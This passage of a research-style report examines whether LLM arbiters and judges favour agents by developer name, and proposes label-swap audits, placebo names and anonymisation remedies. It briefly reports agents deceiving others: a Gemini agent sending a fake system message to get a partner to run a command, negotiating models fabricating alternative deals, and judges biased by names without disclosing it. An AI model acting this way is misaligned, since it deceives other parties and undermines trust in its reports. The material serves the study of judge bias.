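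The researchers changed the partner's actual model along with its name, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the name. A Gemini partner may write politer messages than a Grok partner and get more help for that reason. Separating the two effects would require showing the same partner under different names.

An agent may also have a sensible reason to care which model its partner is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim nothing. If the partner makes the same choice as the agent with probability s, the expected points are

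cooperate: 3s

defect: 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Cooperation is better when 3s > 5 − 4s, where s is the chance that the partner makes the same choice. That requires s > 5/7, about 71%. A partner that runs the same model might well pass that threshold. The calculation assumes that the agent treats its own choice as evidence of its partner's. If the agent takes the partner's choice as fixed, defecting always earns more.

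*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a graded score of their similarity to a partner to test whether they act on such information. The models differed drastically in how they responded, though some behaved consistently across different games and payoffs. The data used to calculate the score made little or no difference. When models had to judge similarity themselves by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated that reasoning as highly similar to their own. An agent that overestimates similarity in this way could cooperate with a partner that reasons very differently.

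## An arbiter ruling between agents that say who built them

The agents in these groups had to settle their disagreements themselves. In other set-ups, an arbiter can decide between agents with competing claims. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent disagree about whether a delivery was late, and each sends a statement to a third model, which acts as arbiter. The seller's agent begins with "I am an agent built by Google." That sentence is irrelevant to whether the delivery was late, but it could still change the ruling.

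As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests whether an arbiter's rulings change when agents say who built them. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) compared models' rulings on disputed prediction markets with the final outcomes and found close agreement. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) used models to mediate between people. In negotiations between agents, *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied what the agents knew about each other's preferences, values and costs. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested for bias towards search rank and the order of proposals. None of them appears to have varied the name of a party's developer, so the claims about arbiters below are inferred from experiments on other tasks.

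### The nearest experiments

Cassel and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 work on a procurement task in which it could give resources to a partner agent, and they varied the partner's name independently of the model behind it. Claude gave resources 51% of the time when the partner was GPT-5.5 under the name Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when the partner was Opus 4.8 under the name GPT-5.5. The name had a significant effect and the real model did not. Claude rated the capability of both named models at about 75 out of 100, so a belief that Opus was more capable doesn't explain the gap.

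Claude was giving away its own resources here, to one partner at a time, whereas an arbiter hears both parties and gives up nothing by favouring one. That could make the effect larger, since *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* found that favouritism mostly disappeared once the agent had to give something up. But arbiters are usually instructed to be impartial, which might make the effect smaller.

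An arbiter may also favour the company that developed it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had coding agents grade answers that a file attributed to different models, although a single model had written them all. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents mostly did not indicate that the names had affected their grades. In an exploratory test, models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. An arbiter that can look up records might similarly search harder for evidence supporting a party it favours. Betley and colleagues caution that the biases they found are often small and that they developed most of their tests on Claude.

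In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) swapped the model family names shown beside a group of agents and found that this changed whose answer the coordinating model acted on. In their printed examples, however, the group's members change along with the labels.

Records of past rulings can't replace an experiment, because they don't separate the effect of an agent's claimed maker from differences in how agents write and argue. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored customer-service agents, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own model family. But those agents wrote different replies, so the judges may have preferred the style. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Gemini consistently got more out of a deal than a theoretical benchmark predicted, so if Gemini agents won most of their disputes, they might simply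 be arguing better. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes that nobody had tested whether verdicts depend on the judge's vendor when that vendor also built some of the agents under evaluation. Its own test has a second judge re-grade a sample of the work, but it doesn't change the names the judge sees.

### From marking a text to settling a dispute

Labels tend to shift choices more than ratings, and an arbiter usually has to choose a winner, whereas a judge can give two essays the same mark. Favoring one party also hurts the other. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lending service whose agent offers less credit to GPT agents than to Claude agents. The customers who sent the GPT agents would be treated unfairly because of the software they used.

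The announcement is also written by a party with an interest in the outcome, as part of its own statement, x in the formula E ← P(x ⊕ C). Most labels so far belonged to the context C, which the system's developer controls. An experimenter can still isolate the name's effect by changing only the name, but the arbiter may now react to the act of announcing as well. A party that mentions its developer unprompted could seem to be asking for favours, and the arbiter might hold that against it.

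When an agent says who built it, the opposing agent reads that too. The opponent might concede sooner or argue harder against a well-known rival, just as Del Giudice and colleagues' agents changed whom they supported when they saw model family names. Replaying a finished dispute with the names swapped measures only the arbiter's reaction. Having the agents argue the dispute again under the swapped names measures the combined effect on everyone involved, but the arguments also change.

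An agent's statement about who built it can be true but unclear. For example, an airline's booking agent that runs on an OpenAI model could name either the airline or OpenAI as its developer.

### Statements that authors make about their own papers

The best evidence on announcements by interested parties comes from peer review. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, requires authors to state how they used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to its 2027 meeting, changed only this statement, and had six AI reviewers rate each version from 0 to 10. Admitting to AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference compared with stating that no AI was used. Three reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that AI tools had planned and run the experiments as a research agent, with the authors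 reviewing each step.

Some versions named the agent's model. The table shows the change in rating compared with "no AI". The model Jev returns probabilities instead of text, and its figures are averages weighted by those probabilities. The other models gave a rating without writing a review.

| Reviewer | Agent, no model named | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.44 | −0.73 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
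| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.11 |

All four reviewers took off more points for ChatGPT than for Claude. The gap was 0.41 points for Jev and at most 0.18 for the others. ChatGPT also lost more points in a second reading of Jev's answers and when the other three wrote a review first. Leysen and colleagues tested each name only against "no AI", so we can't say which of the gaps between names are more than chance. The statements also describe a tool the authors used, whereas an arbiter would learn who built the agents themselves.

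Small changes in ratings had large effects on decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers and let one accepted paper at a time disclose the unnamed agent. Gemini 4 Argon, which had lowered its ratings by 0.48 points on average, rejected 16 percentage points more of these papers than when it reviewed them again with the "no AI" statement. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had lowered its ratings by only 0.19 points but rejected 18 percentage points more.

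If every paper disclosed using an agent and lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. Similarly, an arbiter that penalizes all announcements equally favors neither party if both make one, but it disadvantages a party whose opponent stays silent. Leysen and colleagues point out that authors have an incentive to understate their use of AI when a reviewer penalizes disclosure.

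### Why every party would claim the favoured name

An arbiter might have a reason to consider who built an agent, because agents sometimes make claims that nobody can check, and some models invent them more often than others. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some negotiating models fabricated the alternative deals they claimed to have, and that o4-mini did so most. If an arbiter knew how often each developer's agents told the truth, it could use the developer's name to decide how much to believe a claim.

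This works only while the names are true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all agents come from developer X and half from Y. X's agents make true claims 80% of the time and Y's 60%. If a share c of Y's agents announce that they come from X, the probability that a claim is true when the speaker announces X is

P(true | announces X) = (0.8 + 0.6c) / (1 + c)

The probability for an agent that claims to come from X is 80% if no Y agent lies about its developer, 73% if half of them do, and 70% if all of them do. It is only 60% for an agent that admits to coming from Y, so each Y agent gains by claiming X instead. Once they all do, the name X carries no information, because 70% is the average for all agents.

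An arbiter that made this calculation would then ignore the name. A language model might not, because its opinion of X comes from its training text and doesn't change when agents start to lie. Its preference would cancel out if both parties claimed to be X, but if only one did, the other would be at a disadvantage for telling the truth.

An agent that knew which model the arbiter was might also benefit from claiming to come from the same family. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that telling models how similar a partner is to them can induce cooperation. The claim wouldn't always help, since Grok 4.3 treated other Grok agents worse than it treated the rest.

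It is unclear how often agents would lie about their developer, but they sometimes deceive others for their own benefit. In one of Cassel and colleagues' settings, a Gemini agent trying to get space in a shared computing queue used a fake system message to tell its partner that the simulation had ended and ask it to run a clean-up command. The partners generally recognised that such messages came from the other agent. Agents can also name the wrong developer by mistake, as models often do when their prompt doesn't identify them.

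An experimenter could adapt the design of *Toolflation* (2026) to test whether more agents start claiming the developer that the arbiter favours. *Toolflation* has seller agents rewrite their tool descriptions before each of nineteen rounds in which a buyer agent chooses among the tools, and it counts unsupported claims at the start and the end. In a version with an arbiter, the parties would revise their opening statements after seeing who had won, and the experimenter would count how many claimed a developer that hadn't built them.

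An arbiter usually can't check an agent's claim about who built it. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) describes A2A, a protocol that agents use to find and contact each other. A2A did not require a cryptographic signature on Agent Cards, in which agents describe themselves, and an unsigned card is hardly better evidence than the agent's own word.

### A label-swap audit

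A developer can measure an arbiter's reaction to names, without knowing who should have won, by swapping the two parties' names and checking whether the same argument still wins. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) used a similar test on decisions about one person at a time. It changed an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a university, in 3,000 short cases and checked whether the decision flipped.

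In an invented example, an arbiter rules on 200 disputes between a party labelled X and a party labelled Y. It then rules on each dispute again, with the same statements in the same order but the labels swapped.

| Result of the two rulings | Disputes | Rulings won by the name X |
|---|---|---|
| The same party wins both times | 170 | 170 of 340 |
| Whichever party bears the name X wins | 24 | 48 of 48 |
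| Whichever party bears the name Y wins | 6 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 200 | 218 of 400 |

The name X won 218 of 400 rulings (54.5%), which is close to an even split. But in 30 of the 200 disputes (15%), the winner changed when the names did. Some of those changes may be due to chance.

A sign test checks whether the arbiter favours one of the names. If it favoured neither, each of the 30 changed disputes would be equally likely to go to X or Y, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6, in either direction, would be about 0.001.

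The 54.5% understates the problem because the 170 stable disputes pull it towards 50%. A party that wins both times bears the name X once and Y once, so each of these disputes adds one win to each name. If a disputes go to whoever is called X, b go to whoever is called Y, and n is the total, the share of rulings won by X is

share = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2n

Only the difference between a and b counts, here 18, so changes in opposite directions cancel out, as in any average effect.

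The share is also a poor basis for a significance test, because the rulings come in pairs about the same dispute and so aren't independent. Treating the 400 rulings as independent coin tosses gives a p-value of about 0.08 for 218 wins, which might lead a developer to conclude that the arbiter was neutral.

### Reruns, blind runs and placebo names

Exchanging the names is only part of the audit. A complete one would include these runs:

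| Run | First party's announcement | Second party's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | X | Y |
| Exchanged | Y | X |
| Identical rerun | same as before | same as before |
| Blind | none | none |
| One-sided | X or Y | none, then the reverse |
| Placebo | invented name | another invented name, X or Y |

Some rulings would change even if the names stayed the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran two fixed judges ten times on the same 80 prompts. Verdicts flipped about 3% of the time with one judge and 6% to 8% with the other. Suppose identical reruns of the arbiter change the winner in 12 of the 200 disputes. Chance changes should favour X and Y about equally, so they would account for about 6 of the 24 disputes that went to X and all 6 that went to Y. That leaves about 18 disputes, or 9%, where the name changed the winner, all in favour of X.

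The sign test shows that the arbiter leans towards X, but not how many of the 30 changes the names caused, so it can't provide this correction.

Blind runs, in which neither party announces a developer, detect changes that swapping the names misses. Suppose the party that wins under both arrangements of names loses the blind run in 20 of the 170 stable disputes. If reruns show that chance explains only a few of these reversals, the announcements affected the rulings regardless of which party had which name, perhaps by distracting the arbiter from a weak argument. One-sided runs then show whether X's name helps it or Y's name hurts it.

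Placebo names test whether reputation matters. If an invented developer beats Y as often as X does, the arbiter is probably biased against Y rather than towards X. Swapping two invented names should change no more rulings than an identical rerun does. If it changes more, that would suggest a fault in the audit or a reaction to the words themselves. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) ran a similar check by naming two algorithms either "A" and "B" or with random strings, and found no difference in how well models chose the better one. In the main experiments, models' stated trust and their choices were biased in different directions, so asking an arbiter whether it favours a developer can't replace the audit.

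In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Order could easily matter more than a name, so the developer should swap the parties' names while keeping the parties in the same order, then repeat the whole audit with the order reversed.

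The audit should also use the system prompt the arbiter will have in practice, because its reaction to a name may depend on which model it identifies as. A result for X and Y doesn't cover other developers. Five developers make ten pairs, so 200 disputes per pair with two rulings each would take 4,000 rulings, before any of the extra runs.

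## Hiding labels and other remedies

A developer whose judge reacts to names can remove the names, change how the judge reaches its verdict, or use several judges. Experimenters have tried four remedies on identity labels: removing the label, telling the judge to be neutral, letting it reason before it answers, and making it collect evidence before it states a preference. They tested other remedies, such as disguising an author's style or retraining the judge, on other biases, so those results are only weak evidence of how the remedies would work on labels.

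### Removing names and metadata

The label effect is measured against a blind condition, so it is zero by definition when the judge sees no label. In the group games, factions disappeared when agents couldn't see each other's model family, and Choi and colleagues' debating agents gave up fewer correct answers without the tags. Hiding labels is easy, because the developer only has to leave a few fields out of the prompt, but it fails when a name reaches the judge some other way.

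Software can easily drop the names it adds itself, such as those in filenames, message headers and author fields. Names inside the work are harder to remove, because a program that deletes every "Claude" would also damage an essay about Claude Debussy.

"Unknown" isn't a neutral replacement for a name. Both judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study preferred texts labelled as written by a human or a language model to texts labelled as coming from "an unknown source". It is safer to leave the field out or use the same wording for every text.

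Agents in a group need some way to refer to each other, and Del Giudice and colleagues numbered them in the unlabelled condition. Numbers work because no two agents share one, whereas a colour shared by several agents was enough to produce factions. If agents remember earlier tasks, the numbers should change for each task, or they could learn which number belongs to which model.

Agents can also name themselves in their messages. None of the unlabelled agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' groups of 12 mentioned a model family, but they had no obvious reason to, whereas a party to a dispute might. The developer could ban such announcements and have a program replace them with a placeholder before the arbiter reads the statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both parties always announce their model's developer and the program misses 5% of announcements, independently of each other.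 The arbiter will then see a brand on only one side in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of disputes. Sometimes the names are part of the dispute, for instance if the parties disagree about whose agent accepted an order. The arbiter then needs at least a consistent pseudonym for each company.

A text's style may reveal its author even after every name is removed, but models don't always recognise the style, and style alone produced no factions in the group games.

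### Telling the judge to be neutral

Some developers leave the names in and tell the judge to ignore them. The judge prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025), a paper on inconsistent judges, includes the instruction "Do not favor certain names of the assistants." Ye and colleagues gave their judges a similar instruction, which may have helped, but the names still changed more verdicts than a plain rerun did.

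The instruction to be "neutral and unbiased" also had little effect in the business-advice tests by Lehr and colleagues. It didn't mention names, so a more specific instruction might work better.

Telling a judge to ignore names assumes that it can detect how much a name has changed its verdict and correct for it. Judges rarely mention the label in their written reasons, so there is little evidence that they can do this. A judge might also overcorrect. In an invented example, a famous name raises a score by 0.3 points without the instruction and lowers it by 0.2 with it, so the instruction replaces one label effect with another of nearly the same size. To detect this, an experimenter would need scores with and without the name, each with and without the instruction.

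### Letting the judge reason first

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. The identity test used the 4-billion-parameter model and added a sentence that identified one of two assistants as "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert". The next table shows consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same. Its last row comes from a separate test that added an irrelevant sentence, for example that the assistant volunteers at an animal shelter.

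| Added sentence | Type of question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Chat | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Identity | Difficult chat | 85.7% | 83.7% |
| Identity | Safety | 94.9% | 95.7% |
| Identity | Reasoning | 86.5% | 96.6% |
| Identity | Average | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant | Average | 89.2% | 93.8% |

The average gain of two points for identity comes entirely from the reasoning questions. On the other questions, the average falls from 92.8% to 92.1%. The paper calls the improvement consistent across all biases and question types, but for identity it isn't. The small drops on chat questions could be due to chance, since the whole test used only 1,000 examples.

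The gain on the reasoning questions probably has little to do with names. The model's accuracy on such questions rose from 77% to 96% when it could reason, and a judge that has worked out the right answer should be less likely to change its verdict, whether or not names are involved.

The irrelevant sentence is a placebo. Without reasoning, it changed more verdicts (10.8%) than the identity sentence did (8.8%), so there is no sign that this judge reacted to the identities in particular. The averages also combine the three identities (the judge's own family, a rival and a human expert), which hides any differences among them.

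Reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. That is reasonable for a more accurate judge, but these results don't show that reasoning protects it from being swayed by names. Reasoning helped in Soffer and colleagues' peer-pressure test but didn't prevent factions in the group games.

### Collecting the evidence before choosing

A judge that picks a winner before explaining why can make its explanation fit the choice. Proof-Before-Preference has the judge record its evidence, which it can't change later, then score the texts, and then rank them. Its developers tested it on 1,000 summaries, changing the labels and adding placebo labels, and report that verdicts depended markedly less on such cues than with the baseline methods. Among the remedies that leave the label in view and have been tested on labels, this is the most promising.

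Listing the evidence doesn't ensure that a judge follows it, though. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that took a side when the evidence was mixed, even though their instructions allowed them to say it was mixed. In one condition, the judges had to list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. In most cases where they wrongly took a side, they had listed evidence against their verdict. The rate was lower for the two open-weight judges, at 47% and 35%. These claims had no identity labels, but a judge that overrides its own list could also do so in favour of a name.

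A label can also affect which evidence the judge lists. If a judge looks harder for flaws in a text labelled "Gemini", it will record more of them, and finalizing the list at that point will preserve the bias. The developer can avoid this by collecting the evidence in one conversation without the label and asking for the verdict in another. The verdict rarely needs the label either, so a developer who can hide it in the first conversation can usually hide it in both.

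### Disguising the author's style

Researchers tested the remaining remedies on biases that don't come from identity labels. The remedy closest to hiding a name is hiding the style of a text, which Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried on unlabelled answers in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers in both orders. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and only the verdicts that were the same in both orders.

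Harmful self-preference means that a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. The larger models were better judges overall, but they were much less accurate when their own answer was wrong. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its comparisons with other models, although its answer was better in only 66%. In the harmful cases, judges were more likely to prefer answers that they recognised as their own (a correlation of 0.63).

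The first remedy was to replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, chose the words, avoiding any that appeared in the question. The judges then recognised their own answers less often and picked the wrong answer less often. To check whether the new words had made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that hadn't written them, and those judges changed their preferences much less. People who compared 500 examples also found the original and edited answers equally good.

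In the second remedy, each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This failed, as judges recognised their own answers and preferred their own wrong answers more often than before. Mahbub and Feng explain that when the style is the same, the judge can still tell the answers apart by their content and picks the one it agrees with. Another possible reason is that judges weaken arguments they disagree with when they paraphrase them.

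Mahbub and Feng also swapped the explanations, so that the competitor's correct answer came with the judge's explanation and the judge's wrong answer came with the competitor's. The three larger models then chose the correct answer more often, even though it contradicted their original choice. Style and agreement therefore both affect the verdict, and hiding style can address only the influence of style. Mahbub and Feng conclude that nobody can remove self-preference completely, because a judge would have to decide without relying on what it believes is correct.

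Restyling also worked on code. Mahbub and Feng took programs written by two Llama models, rewrote them in a different idiom and checked that they still passed their tests. The judges then recognised their own programs less often and judged more accurately. Tests can confirm that a rewritten program still works, but there is no such check for an essay, and a rewritten essay is no longer quite the work submitted.

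Asking the judge to reason step by step doesn't remove this kind of self-preference either. Roytburg and colleagues tested this approach on maths problems and corrected the results for general errors in judging. Three Qwen judges still favoured their own answers by 8 to 19 points, while two Llama judges showed no clear preference.

### Training a judge against a bias

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, a test covering 12 biases. The one closest to identity labels is "authority", which concerns citations inside an answer, not claims about who wrote it. The researchers took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, added an authoritative-sounding reference to the other, and removed such references from the preferred one. These changes made 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts wrong, compared with 5.6% for o4-mini,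 10.6% for DeepSeek-R1, 20.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

To train judges against such biases, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed the misleading feature. They rewarded the judge for choosing the better answer. Averaged over all 12 biases, this training reduced the share of Qwen2.5-7B's correct verdicts that a bias overturned from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without these examples reduced it only to 20.7%. These averages don't show how much the training reduced authority bias alone.

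Training raised the judge's accuracy from 61.4% to 77.4% on the manipulated pairs, but only from 71.8% to 72.1% on the originals, so it ended up more accurate on the manipulated pairs. In the training examples, the bad answers had added features such as citations, so the judge may have learned to penalize these features instead of ignoring them. If so, it could also mark down an answer with a good citation.

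Training data meant to teach a judge to ignore names should therefore attach each name equally often to better and worse answers. If "ChatGPT" appeared only on the worse ones, the judge would learn a new bias against it. The amount of this training also matters. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of examples meant to reduce bias from a fifth to a half, the judge's agreement with the reference verdicts on one general test fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

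### Swapping and averaging

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine remedies for biases such as position, length and formatting. One was to show each pair of answers in both orders and declare a tie if the verdict changed. On ordinary conversations, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human verdicts by 4.7 points. On a test where one answer was clearly better, it lowered the agreement of three other judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points, because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties.

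A developer could judge each pair again with the names swapped and declare a tie if the winner changes. In the invented label-swap audit, 30 of the 200 disputes would end in a tie. An arbiter has to name a winner, so those 30 would still need a blind ruling or a human decision.

Averaging the marks of several judges is another common remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. Soumik cites work in which diverse panels were more reliable and work in which adding perspectives amplified some biases. For a label, the result depends on how much of the effect the judges share. If μ is the shared part and d₁ to dₘ are the m judges' own deviations from it, then

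label effect on the panel's average = μ + (d₁ + … + dₘ) / m

If the deviations are independent, the typical size of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of judges, while the shared shift μ stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is −0.12 and a typical deviation is 0.30. With nine judges, the average of their deviations is typically about 0.10, but the panel still takes off about 0.12 points on average.

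In Popov's second experiment, all three judges penalised model names by nearly the same amount compared with human names, so a panel of the three would have kept nearly the whole penalty. A panel of the code reviewers from the LessWrong experiment would do better, because names tended to make Qwen more willing to merge and gpt-oss less willing.

A panel with one judge from each of several developers may still be unfair. Suppose each judge adds 0.3 points to work labelled as its own family's. On a panel of three, each judge's family gains 0.1 points in the average score, and a fourth company with no judge gains nothing. Excluding judges from their own family's cases removes the bonus, but then different judges mark different contestants, and whoever runs the panel has to correct for how strict each judge is.

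### What anonymity costs

Deleting names everywhere makes errors harder to trace. If an agent approves a faulty payment, someone has to find out which model did it and which company is responsible. Developers also need to know which version of a model produced an error before they can fix it.

Auditors also need to know the names. Popov could detect that Gemini 4 Argon favoured unlabelled texts from its own model family only because he knew who had written each one. Without the names, the judge would have looked impartial because the labels were hidden from it. A label-swap audit also requires a record of who the parties were.

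Names also help with routing, which means sending each task to a model that is good at it. A developer who knows that one model handles contracts well and another writes safer code can choose between them by name.

Information about sources can also improve verdicts. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), judges read news reports and decided whether a claim was true. Gemini Pro accepted none of the false claims when a note on the reports' origin accompanied three or ten copies of a report. When it could also answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note. If a developer removes everything about the reports' origin, a judge can't distinguish copies of one report from independent confirmations. The developer can keep this information without naming anyone, for instance by noting that reports 2 to 10 reproduce report 1.

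The duty to mark AI-made content is easier to reconcile with anonymity, because the mark is for readers. A platform can publish an article with its AI notice and leave the notice out of the copy that a judge scores. A conference can have one reviewer check the authors' statement about their use of AI and another review the paper without seeing it. These approaches avoid penalising honest authors for the disclosure, but they don't work when it is part of the text itself, such as a sentence or a watermark.

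### An orchestrator that keeps the names

Del Giudice and colleagues propose a compromise for systems with an orchestrator, a component that assigns tasks and passes messages between agents. The orchestrator would have information on which provider's model each agent runs on and use it for routing, calibration, debugging and accountability. The agents would receive only descriptions of what the others can do, and only where the task requires it. Peer review often works in a similar way, with an editor who knows the authors and referees who don't.

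For a judge, the process could run as follows:

1. The orchestrator gives each piece of work a random number and stores the model's name and version in a log.
2. It removes names and metadata and sends the work to the judge.
3. The judge returns a verdict on the numbered work.
4. The orchestrator adds the verdict to the log and applies any rule that depends on the model.

The last step lets the system use a model's track record without showing the model's name to the judge. In the invented code-review example, code that had passed review was safe enough to merge if it came from model X but not if it came from model Y. An orchestrator could work this out from measured bug rates, which the developer can update, instead of relying on the reviewer's impression of a brand. It would then merge X's code and test Y's, and the reviewer would only have to report whether it found a bug.

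Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test an orchestrator that gives agents descriptions of abilities. Three agents described as "strong at maths" share a label, and agents formed factions around labels as arbitrary as colours, so these descriptions might divide them too. A detailed description could also identify the model, for example if only one model on the market can read documents of a certain length. It's safer for the orchestrator to use the descriptions for routing and show agents as few of them as possible.

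If the orchestrator is a language model, it could also have the bias it is supposed to prevent, and favour a brand when it assigns work or decides whose answer to act on. The rules that use names should therefore be ordinary code that a person can inspect. A company that runs the orchestrator and builds some of the agents has a reason to bend those rules. An outside auditor could check for this if the log records routing decisions as well as verdicts.

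Hiding names from the arbiter until it rules is easiest when one developer runs the whole system. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent from different companies have no common orchestrator, so a third party, such as the marketplace where they met, would have to hold the names. It could release them once the ruling is final, so that the losing side can check whether its opponent and the arbiter came from the same developer.
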